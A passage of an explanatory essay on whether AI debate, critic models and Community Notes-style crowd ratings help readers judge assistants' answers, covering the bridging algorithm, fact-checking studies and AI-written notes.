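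The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Accepting the chatbot's answer every time would have scored 75%. But people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the effect is real, it helps explain the weak overall result, because the chatbot got only one question in four wrong. A 16-point gain on those questions alone would raise overall accuracy by only 4 points.

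Debate extends the idea by having two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, after which a person decides who is right. AI safety researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, but their experiments also show how readers respond when they see a claim and its rebuttal together.

The best-known results come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read and could not look at, while the debaters had the full text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single adviser who argued for one of the answers, and 60% with no help. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

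The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, so readers knew which quotations were genuine. Everyday critics often lack this advantage. Checking quotations works less well when the dispute is about how to interpret the evidence, or when neither side can prove what a source contains.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged claims about the disease. Debates raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while sessions with a single adviser changed it little (61.4% before and 60.0% after). The advantage over a single adviser was clear among people with mainstream views but too small to be sure of among sceptics.

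When a single adviser argued for a false answer, about half of the people who had started out right switched to it. Debate protected people better. Among people with mainstream views, about 13% of those who started out right switched to the wrong answer after a debate, while about 43% of those who started out wrong switched to the right one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 507 people. The topics were little-known developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser had no significant effect (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it still finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

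Both groups of researchers, like Khan and colleagues, compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Real assistants are usually right far more often, and when an assistant is good, it is hard to do better than simply believing it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using debate, or a similar method, did better than people advised by a leading model that argued for its own best answer.

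Readers may need only one short objection rather than a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and that removing the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The judges, however, were AI models working on problems whose answers a program can check.

### When does an objection help more than it hurts?

Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. If readers start by believing the assistant and respond to an objection as people with mainstream views responded to a debate, a sound objection would correct 43% of them and a false alarm would mislead 13%. Showing objections would then help on balance if more than about 24% of the objections were sound, because at that share the gain from sound objections (0.24 × 43) about equals the loss from false alarms (0.76 × 13).

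Objections from the critic in the table would correct more readers than they mislead only if the assistant is wrong more than about 6% of the time. At a 20% error rate, they would correct about 61 readers in every 1,000 and mislead 16, while at 2% they would correct 6 and mislead 20.

The 6% threshold is only a rough guide. In the debates, a model argued as hard as it could for the false side, while a critic that finds no real fault may write a weaker objection. People in the study also spent about 11 minutes on each claim, whereas a reader in a hurry might ignore most objections, good and bad. And the estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, although wrongly doubting a correct answer often leads to only a minute of extra checking. The estimate still shows that the same critic can help users of one assistant and harm users of a better one.

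### A critic that the reader never sees

Developers can keep a critic model from misleading readers by hiding its objections. Microsoft's Critique, the companion to Council in its Researcher agent, works this way. According to Microsoft's support page, a GPT model generates the report, and a Claude model then checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers everything the user wanted, and whether a citation supports each key claim. The Claude model then writes an improved version, which the user receives.

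In the announcement, gauravanand reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks, than the best system in the original DRACO paper. That system was a rival product, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap reflects every difference between the two products, including the reviewer.

A comparison with Researcher using a single model is more informative about the reviewer. Breadth and depth of analysis improved by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58, all statistically significant gains. These results suggest that the second pass removed more errors than it introduced, although much of the benefit came from fuller coverage and better organisation. They don't show whether a different company's model was necessary, because Microsoft does not report what happens when GPT reviews its own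 draft. GPT-5.2 also did the grading, and models tend to favour answers similar to their own.

A hidden critic can find and state errors (functions 1 and 2 of peer correction) and replace outdated information it comes across during the review (part of function 5). It can't restore what any private answer lacks: a visible rebuttal (function 3), votes (function 4), updates after delivery (the rest of function 5) and an author who faces other readers (function 6). Because readers don't see the objections, they can't reconsider one that the reviewer wrongly dismissed.

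A hidden critic still raises false alarms, and acting on one may replace a correct statement with a wrong one. A critic like the one in the table that acted on every objection to the better assistant would change 147 correct answers along with 14 wrong ones. The reader would see only the changed versions, whereas a visible objection leaves the original answer on the screen.

### Which objections should readers see?

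There is a strong case for hiding objections that software can settle. If a critic model flags that code crashes on an empty list, the system can run the code on one. The assistant should then fix the bug if the code crashes and drop the objection if it doesn't. Showing the dispute would only give the reader more to read and a chance to believe the wrong model. The experiments give little reason to think that a hurried reader would judge the objection more accurately than a test would.

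Software can't settle an objection that depends on the reader's circumstances, such as the one about `overflow:hidden`. In such cases, a critic is most useful if it asks the reader, "This hides anything that doesn't fit in the box. Do visitors need to see it?" This question is unlikely to mislead anyone because it doesn't claim that the answer is wrong.

Readers should also see factual disputes that checking can't resolve, for example when two reliable sources disagree or the only evidence is behind a paywall. For the rest, a short line such as "review changed two claims", with a link to the details, would let a careful reader undo a bad correction without making everyone else read about it.

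A critic model should raise objections more readily when the stakes are higher. An objection with a 9% chance of being sound is worth two minutes of someone's time if ignoring it could lead to a wrong dose or an unsafe login page. OpenAI's λ already lets developers adjust how readily a critic raises objections, and they could set it higher for medicine than for film recommendations.

Even a visible objection usually appears in a private chat, where the reader has to judge it alone. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with human judges. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. This suggests that readers of an AI's answer could help one another just by recording whether they found an objection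 convincing, if they had somewhere to record it.

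## How well do crowds check facts, and how do Community Notes choose what to show?

Readers who record whether an objection convinced them can help later readers, but only if enough of them judge well. Someone also has to combine their verdicts, and a simple count favours whichever side has more participants. Community Notes tries to gather sound verdicts and combine them on a large scale. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026.

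### Can ordinary people judge accuracy?

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) collected accuracy ratings for 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. The raters were 1,128 Americans from an online labour market and three professional fact-checkers. Each of the Americans read the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, while the fact-checkers independently researched all 207. Everyone answered seven questions about each article's accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

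The three professionals could call an article true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell, and they all gave the same answer for only 49.3% of articles. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62, which the researchers used as the standard for the crowd.

Small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with fact-checkers about as closely as fact-checkers agreed with each other. When raters could see who had published the article, the average score of eight people had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the average correlation of 0.62 between fact-checkers. With 22 people it rose to 0.66, which was significantly higher. Individual raters often misjudged articles, but averaging cancelled out many of their mistakes. A rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings of an article cost roughly $0.90.

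However, the crowd had an easier target than the professionals. The researchers compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with one other. An average is less noisy than a single opinion, so it is easier to agree with. If the three were equally reliable, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with one of them (0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3)). *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers’ Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) cites data in the original study's appendix that confirm this. When compared in the same way, the crowd did slightly worse than one fact-checker.

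*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) gave crowds a harder test, collecting 12,883 verdicts from ordinary Americans on 135 popular articles from low-quality news sources within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) gives the study's main results. Crowds matched the professionals' most common verdict on less than 63% of articles, while a single fact-checker matched the other professionals' most common verdict on 72.8%. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining people's answers reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a fact-checker scored on the same articles.

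### Why did the two studies disagree?

Part of the gap in the second study could be due to chance. Resnick and colleagues calculate that a score based on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The studies also differed in several ways that could have affected the results.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sources | Popular articles from low-quality sources |
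| Age of articles | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What the crowd read | Headline and opening lines | Full article |
| Measure of success | Correlation between accuracy scores | Matching the professionals' most common verdict |

A third study, by Resnick and colleagues, helps narrow down the explanation. New raters judged 368 articles, most of them from the other two teams' collections. One group only read the article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third read links that the searchers had submitted. The researchers then measured how well each panel's average rating predicted the rating of a journalist who was not part of the comparison.

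| What the raters did | Panel size needed to match one journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Read it and searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read it and the links others had found | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Crowds also did well on the 98 articles from fringe sources that Godel and colleagues had used, where panels of 19 or more outperformed three journalists, so the choice of articles can't be the whole explanation. Timing is a more likely explanation, because Resnick and colleagues' raters saw these articles weeks or months after publication, when other outlets could already have checked the claims. But Resnick's team also excluded people who failed a short political knowledge quiz, which may have raised the crowd's scores.

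Panels of about five or more raters did better when each rater searched separately than when they shared links. Raters who all read the same few links probably made correlated errors, like the AI agents that had all read the same false passage. Requiring a search may also have put off less careful people, since fewer of those who started that version of the task qualified for it.

All three studies measure agreement with professionals, who can share a blind spot or a political leaning. Liberal raters agreed with the journalists more than conservative raters did, and Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether this came from bias or from differences in expertise. Still, the results suggest that a group of ordinary people can judge an article about as well as one professional if they have evidence to look at. The results are less encouraging for fresh news, where people most need corrections.

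### How bridging works

In these experiments, the researchers decided who rated what. On X, contributors choose which posts to write about and which notes to rate, so an organised group could all rate the same note. X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, it recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Outside researchers pointed out that coordinated voters could abuse this rule.

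X replaced it with bridging, which a team at the company describes in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). The software treats a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept is positive for a generous rater and negative for a harsh one, so a "not helpful" from someone who says it about almost everything counts for less. The product of the two viewpoints captures partisan taste, raising the prediction when the rater's and note's viewpoints have the same sign and lowering it when the signs differ. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

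The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without any data on their politics. It starts with a huge, mostly empty table of who gave which rating to which note, then looks for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. People who tend to like and dislike the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. The software also penalises large numbers, a step called regularisation, which stops a few ratings from giving a note a high score.

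Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all rater intercepts are zero, and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Ignore regularisation. Note A gets 90 ratings from the +1 side, all "helpful", and 10 from the −1 side, of which two are "helpful". For the predictions to match these averages, we need

0.3 + intercept + viewpoint = 1.0 
0.3 + intercept − viewpoint = 0.2

Adding the two equations gives an intercept of 0.30, which makes the note's viewpoint 0.40. Note B gets "helpful" from 75% of the raters on each side. Its viewpoint is zero because the two sides rate it equally, so its intercept is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

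| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 side | 100% | 75% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the −1 side | 20% | 75% |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 92% | 75% |
| Note viewpoint | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Displayed under the old 84% rule | Yes | No |
| Displayed under bridging | No | Yes |

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to be displayed, so X would display only Note B. In this example, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.3. Another thousand approving raters on the +1 side would not raise Note A's intercept, because that side's approval is already at 100%.

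The 0.40 threshold still applied in the data that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues analysed, which run to June 2026. A note already on display can stay up if its score falls to 0.39. X now runs several versions of the formula, and the main one and three variants determine the outcome for 89.4% of notes. Other companies have adopted the general idea. Facebook, Instagram and Threads now have a notes feature, according to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026.

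### Does agreement make a note accurate?

People who usually disagree can still agree on something false, though the evidence suggests this is uncommon, at least in medicine. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. The figure may not apply to subjects where good sources are harder to find.

Some of the accuracy of notes also comes from the work of professionals. Contributors often cite fact-checking organisations, news outlets and Wikipedia, so part of the crowd's work is finding a reliable source and attaching it to the right post. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* that community efforts cannot replace professional fact-checkers. If fact-checking organisations closed, volunteers would have fewer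 sources to cite.

### What happens when a note appears?

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what people believe. They showed posts to representative samples of Twitter users, randomly chose who would also see a note, and asked whether people agreed with summaries of the posts' claims. Helpful notes reduced agreement with misleading claims by about 26%, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. In another randomised test, on Twitter itself, people who saw a post with a note chosen by bridging were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it.

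These experiments measured individual decisions. A person who doesn't repost something also prevents their followers from passing it on, so the total effect could be larger. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) measured this total effect by tracking 40,074 posts for which contributors had proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,753 of them.

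For each of these 6,753 posts, the researchers built a "synthetic control", an average of posts that never got a displayed note, weighted to match the real post's growth in views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect by comparing the real post with its synthetic control over the next 48 hours.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
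|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The researchers also ran a placebo test, treating each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour. The method can't rule out that news outlets sometimes debunked a claim at about the time raters agreed on a note, which would account for some of the fall in reposts. But the company's own randomised test also found a substantial reduction, which such a coincidence could not explain.

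Notes were associated with larger reductions when they were moderately long and in simple language, and when the post contained a picture or video. If a note says that a photograph is from another country, readers can understand the problem at once.

The effect on people who write misleading posts is less clear. *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Wirtschafter and Majumder) examined notes from before March 2023 and found that people were no more likely to delete a post with a displayed note than one whose proposed note stayed hidden. People whose posts had notes gained a median of about 500 followers that week, probably because the posts had gone viral. Later studies cited in *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) did find that people deleted more posts after a note appeared. A note may therefore give some people a reason to be careful, but a viral post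 can still gain them followers.

### Do people trust notes more than fact-checkers?

Trust is one of the main arguments for using a crowd. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, considered fact-checkers biased. De and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to trust community notes more than warnings from third-party fact-checkers.

People may trust notes more because they include an explanation, rather than because volunteers wrote them. A note gives reasons and usually a link, while a warning label may say only that a post is false. An equally clear note by a professional might be trusted just as much.

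Bridging may also help by avoiding notes that irritate half of their readers. When Wojcik and colleagues showed survey respondents randomly chosen notes, people across the political spectrum found the notes selected by bridging more helpful than those selected by the 84% rule.

### How late do notes arrive?

Slaughter and colleagues' results imply that most reposts and views happen before a note appears. A note cut later reposts by 45.7% but total reposts by only 11.4%, so about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note (11.4 ÷ 45.7 ≈ 0.25). For views, the same calculation puts 59% before the note, or about 1.7 million of the 2.9 million views the average post would have received without one.

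Speed therefore matters more than modest improvements to the notes. If the notes had appeared after a quarter of the reposts instead of three quarters, and had the same effect from then on, they would have reduced total reposts by about 34%. These averages give most weight to very popular posts, and they come from 2023, before X expanded the program worldwide.

A note takes time because somebody has to see the post, find a source and write the note, and then people with different viewpoints have to rate it. X could show notes sooner by requiring fewer ratings, but more of them would be wrong or one-sided. In November 2025, X began testing a new way of combining ratings after criticism that notes were too slow, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

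### Why do most notes stay hidden?

De and colleagues report that X never displays a note on 91% of the posts for which contributors have proposed one. In the same paper, they report that 12.5% of such posts have had a note attached, which would leave 87.5% without one. By either figure, the public sees no correction on about nine in ten posts that a volunteer considered worth correcting.

Coverage has fallen since Slaughter and colleagues collected their data, when X displayed notes on 16.9% of the posts. Even at that coverage, an 11.4% reduction in reposts of the posts with displayed notes would amount to only about 2% fewer reposts overall, if posts with and without displayed notes were equally popular. The real figure could be higher if displayed notes were mostly on popular posts.

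Some hidden notes should stay hidden, because contributors can make mistakes, attack opinions or write a second note that adds nothing to the first. But raters seldom reject a note outright. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful", 87.1% "needs more ratings" and about 3.5% "not helpful".

The label "needs more ratings" covers both notes with too few ratings and notes with plenty of ratings from people who disagree. Note A in the example would carry this label despite its 100 ratings, and more ratings of the same kind would not change the label.

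De and colleagues give the example of a post on X claiming that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One contributor wrote a note saying that a president lacked the authority to do so, and linked to an article about a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another contributor's note began with "He's not going to do it", which Biden's supporters might well have taken as a jibe. A third wrote that the administration was planning something else, a ban on including medical debt in credit reports. All three notes still needed more ratings. Each contained something useful, but readers would have had to see at least two to understand the issue fully.

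Raters may also avoid notes about claims that take more effort to research. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that contributors were less likely to rate such notes. If so, a simple mistake about a photograph will get a correction more easily than a misleading use of economic statistics.

### Will enough people keep writing?

Only 29% of the people who wrote notes in the first half of 2023 were still writing them in the first half of 2025. Newer authors have been leaving faster. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still active a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

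A volunteer project can survive high turnover if enough new people join. By late 2024, X had opened the program to users worldwide, and the number of people writing notes each month had settled at around 40,000. That expansion can't be repeated, so X now has to recruit replacements from people who could already have joined. The program also depends heavily on a few authors. Since 2024, the most active 1% have written 36% of the notes rated helpful, so losing a few hundred of them could matter more than losing thousands of occasional contributors.

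The low display rate may be to blame, since most authors write notes that the public will never see. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing first-time authors whose notes scored just above the display threshold of 0.40 with those whose notes scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be about equally good, so a difference in what their authors do next is probably due to whether X displayed their notes.

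Having a first note displayed raised the chance of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 69%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the effect could be zero or large. In May 2025, a fault briefly made all notes on X invisible, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many contributors evidently care whether the public sees notes, although some may have stopped because they thought the system was broken.

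David Rand, one of Allen's co-authors, anticipated the problem in 2021. In an interview quoted by ZME Science, he worried less about zealots taking over than about nobody turning up, which he called "a classic public goods problem". Everyone benefits from a correction, but one person has to do the work of writing it. AI note writers now do much of this work, and Grok may have given some volunteers another reason to stop. People still have to rate the notes, but they could be paid. The raters in Allen and colleagues' study earned about nine cents per article.

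### True notes that one side rejects

Note A could be a careful correction of a false claim that the −1 side wants to believe, or an unfair attack that the +1 side enjoys. The ratings might be identical in both cases, and the formula would then score the note 0.30 either way. Bridging keeps unfair notes off the site, but it also hides accurate ones that a large group dislikes. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many one-sided notes are accurate, which none of these studies measured.

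In the simplified example, the two sides' approval rates must average at least 70%, so even if everyone on one side finds a note helpful, at least 40% of the other side must agree. That threshold is reasonable for a note about a doctored photograph but hard to meet for one about election fraud. Wirtschafter and Majumder warned in 2023 that consensus would be hardest to reach on charged subjects such as elections. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite more recent work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who argue that the design of Community Notes leads it to moderate polarising posts too little.

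A group can also remove a note by organising against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a post in which the account Shadow of Ezra claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The journalists found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

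The formula shows how the campaign could have removed the note, but the sequence of events doesn't prove that it did, since other raters may have disliked the note too. In the simplified example, a note that 90% of each side finds helpful has an intercept of 0.60. If hostile raters reduce approval on one side to 45%, the intercept falls to 0.375 and the note disappears, even if the other side still approves of it as much as before. Under bridging, one group can get a note removed much more easily than it can get one displayed.

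There is still a good case for requiring agreement. If 80% of one side rejects a note, displaying it may persuade few of them and make them trust other notes less. Without the requirement, the larger side could also attach its opinions to the smaller side's posts. But hiding an accurate note keeps it from undecided readers who might have found it convincing. Allen and colleagues mention another risk, the implied truth effect, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that someone has checked the claim.

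X might be able to show more of the accurate notes without lowering its threshold if it changed how people rate them. In Resnick and colleagues' study, the correlation between liberal and conservative ratings of political articles in one collection was 0.69 when people only read the article, and 0.81 when they also had to look for evidence. Some of the partisan disagreement therefore came from people judging without checking. If X required raters to open a note's source first, more true notes might get approval from both sides, but the extra work would probably reduce the number of ratings.

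Resnick and colleagues also suggest assigning cases to raters, as a court does with jurors, instead of letting people choose what to rate. A Telegram channel could still tell its subscribers how to vote on a note, but few of them would be assigned to rate it.

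## Could community notes be attached to an assistant's answers?

Everyone who opens a post on X sees the same text, so one approved note can serve all its later readers. An assistant's answer is usually private, its wording changes from run to run, and often only one person reads it. Notes are also slow to arrive. Bobek and colleagues found that, on posts people had asked Grok about, the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours to appear. By then, someone who asked an assistant about a scroll bar has already used the code.

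A single reader would rarely justify the work of rating a note, either. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the US think tank R Street, volunteers gave about 304 ratings for every AI-written note that X displayed, including ratings of notes that failed. If a rating takes 1.5 minutes, as R Street assumes, each displayed note took 7.6 hours of volunteers' time.

But many answers repeat the same claims. If thousands of people ask how to remove a scroll bar, a large share may read that `overflow:hidden` will do it. A note attached to that claim, rather than to one person's answer, could appear wherever an assistant repeats it. The table divides the 7.6 hours among the later answers that would carry the note.

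| Later answers that repeat the claim | Volunteers' time per answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 hours |
| 100 | 4.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 27 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.3 seconds |

### Who proposed notes for everything?

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes "community notes for everything", in which a small card with context would appear beside questionable claims anywhere on the internet. AI systems would write the cards, and other software would predict which ones a large consensus of readers would find helpful. A card could therefore appear before anyone had rated it, and readers' reactions would show whether the prediction was right.

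Earlier that year, Li, De and colleagues (2025) had suggested a similar idea in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*: a layer of notes for the whole web that would follow a claim, image or video from site to site. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X. They also imagined a future in which personal AI agents write people's news feeds and answer their questions, and argued that notes approved by people with differing viewpoints could provide some common ground. They did not explain how a note would reach a private answer.

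As of December 2026, no one seems to have run a public pilot of community notes on a chatbot's answers. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) reviews systems in which crowds add context and describes them as features that appear alongside social media posts.

Forethought expects adoption to be harder than building the technology. These tools help most when many people use them, but few people care enough to seek them out, so Forethought suggests adding them to products people already use. For assistants, that means persuading developers to display objections to their own products' answers.

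Forethought also estimates that a good model could assess a tweet-length text and draft any note for 1 to 10 cents. That cost is trivial for a text with thousands of readers but could be prohibitive for a text with one, which is another reason to attach notes to claims.

### A design for notes on claims

The steps below are a design sketch. Li and colleagues propose some of the safeguards and suggest reusing approved notes on similar posts, but nobody has tested the whole system on an assistant.

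1. Detect a recurring claim. Software splits answers into short claims, groups those that mean the same thing and counts how many people have received each one. The hard part is matching. A warning about overflow:hidden is useful under an answer that simply recommends it, but not under one that already gives the warning. Rare claims are especially difficult. Suppose a claim appears in one answer in 10,000. If the software recognises it 95% of the time but also wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the other answers, about half of the notes will appear in the wrong place. Li and colleagues warn that unwanted matches could seriously damage trust, and suggest letting readers vote against a match without voting against the note.

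2. Strip personal details. Only the bare claim leaves the conversation, without the user's name, question or circumstances. The hard part is privacy, because a claim about the only dentist in a small town can identify someone without naming them. The system could ignore any claim that fewer than, say, 1,000 people have received, which would exclude most such cases. But removing too much leaves raters unable to judge. "You can stop taking it after five days" may be right for one drug and dangerous for another, so the software has to keep the drug and remove the patient.

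3. Let people write and rate notes. Each claim gets a public page where people or AI writers propose notes. The hard parts are finding raters and preventing manipulation. People on X come across posts while reading the site, but few would visit a page of claims by chance. An assistant could invite users who had received a claim to rate a note about it. Companies would also have a strong motive to interfere, because a note about a medicine or a program could reach people just as they choose one. Li and colleagues suggest checking that each account belongs to a different person, limiting the influence of any one account and looking for coordinated voting.

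4. Show the note when the claim recurs. The note appears beneath the relevant sentence, with its source. The hard part is delay, since everyone who received the claim before raters approved the note has gone without it. The developer could reduce the harm by adding the note to saved conversations and notifying their owners. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes publishing notes on X by precedent so that good notes are more likely to appear, and a system for assistants might borrow that idea.

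Bridging might also work less well here than on X. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the viewpoints X estimates for its raters closely follow political ideology. Agreement between left and right is reassuring when a note concerns a politician, but it is little evidence that the raters understand CSS. For technical claims, the system might work better if it gave more weight to people whose past ratings proved correct, provided it could check those ratings.

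Someone also has to decide which claims qualify, how closely an answer must match and how much agreement a note needs. If the developer decides in private, it can make the rules so strict that embarrassing notes never appear. X publishes its scoring code and data, so outsiders can check its rules. Wack and Warren audited the code and found the filter that stops X from displaying any note that says a post is accurate. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts Wack and Warren sampled. Raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X displayed none of them. An assistant's developer could also publish its scoring code and data, or let an independent body run the ratings.

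A developer might prefer to correct the assistant so that it stops making the claim the note disputes. If the note is right, this is better for readers than a wrong answer with a correction underneath. But readers couldn't spot a wrong note if the change were silent, so the answer should link to the note, as it should when a hidden critic has changed it.

### What happens when Grok answers in public?

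Grok's replies on X are the closest working example. They are public posts, so other people can reply to them, and contributors can propose notes on them, as on any post.

Many people use Grok to check facts. Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity in one version of their study and almost 1.4 million in another. Indicator, reporting on the version with the lower count, puts these requests at 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues studied Grok alone, in all languages, and classed 17.8% of requests as verification.

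Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Wack and Warren report this result from Renault and colleagues, who had three fact-checkers rate 188 posts. With so few posts, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points. The test is also limited because even a perfect model couldn't match all three fact-checkers when they disagree, and because Grok-3 is now an old model.

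Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts from early 2026 with those of Perplexity's search model. Among posts where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This suggests that Grok wasn't simply guessing, but two models may agree because they share an error.

Readers often can't check Grok's reasoning from its reply. Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

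Few people see public answers, so making answers public doesn't solve the problem of finding a crowd. Half of the Grok replies that Bobek and colleagues collected had no more than 44 views, and the median reply received no likes, reposts or replies. Notes on replies are also rare. Wack and Warren's data included 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, and X displayed a note on one of them. If a hundred people ask Grok about the same rumour in separate threads, a correction to one answer won't appear on the other 99. The public page in the design sketch would collect the objections from all those threads in one place.

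### How good are AI-written notes?

A system for assistants would need far more notes than volunteers could write. Experience on X suggests that AI can draft many of them while people decide which to display. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung describes building the AI that wrote the first such note to win the public's approval. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and raters judge them by the same rules as notes written by people.

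Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one model to search for evidence and another to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. R Street analysed public data on all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI writers. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether AI or human writers did better.

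| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Neither comparison is fair. In R Street's data, 17.6% of human notes said the post was not misleading, so X could never display them. Leaving those out would raise the human rate to about 10.8%. Also, AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post.

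In Li and Bakker's study, human notes usually came before AI notes and received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. About half of the posts had no human note, perhaps in many cases because they didn't need one.

To get around these problems, Li and Bakker analyzed individual ratings, scored from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral raters and almost as much higher among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. They also compared notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18), but the number that would have been displayed did not differ significantly. The AI writer was therefore at least as good as the average volunteer, but not clearly better at getting both sides to agree.

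Its main weakness was writing unnecessary notes. On matched posts, raters who found fault with a note said it was not needed in 36.6% of cases for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes. R Street found the same weakness across AI writers. In one example, a note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Unnecessary notes could be a bigger nuisance under an assistant's answers, where a reader might see several at once.

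### What can people add to a draft?

In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, in which Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

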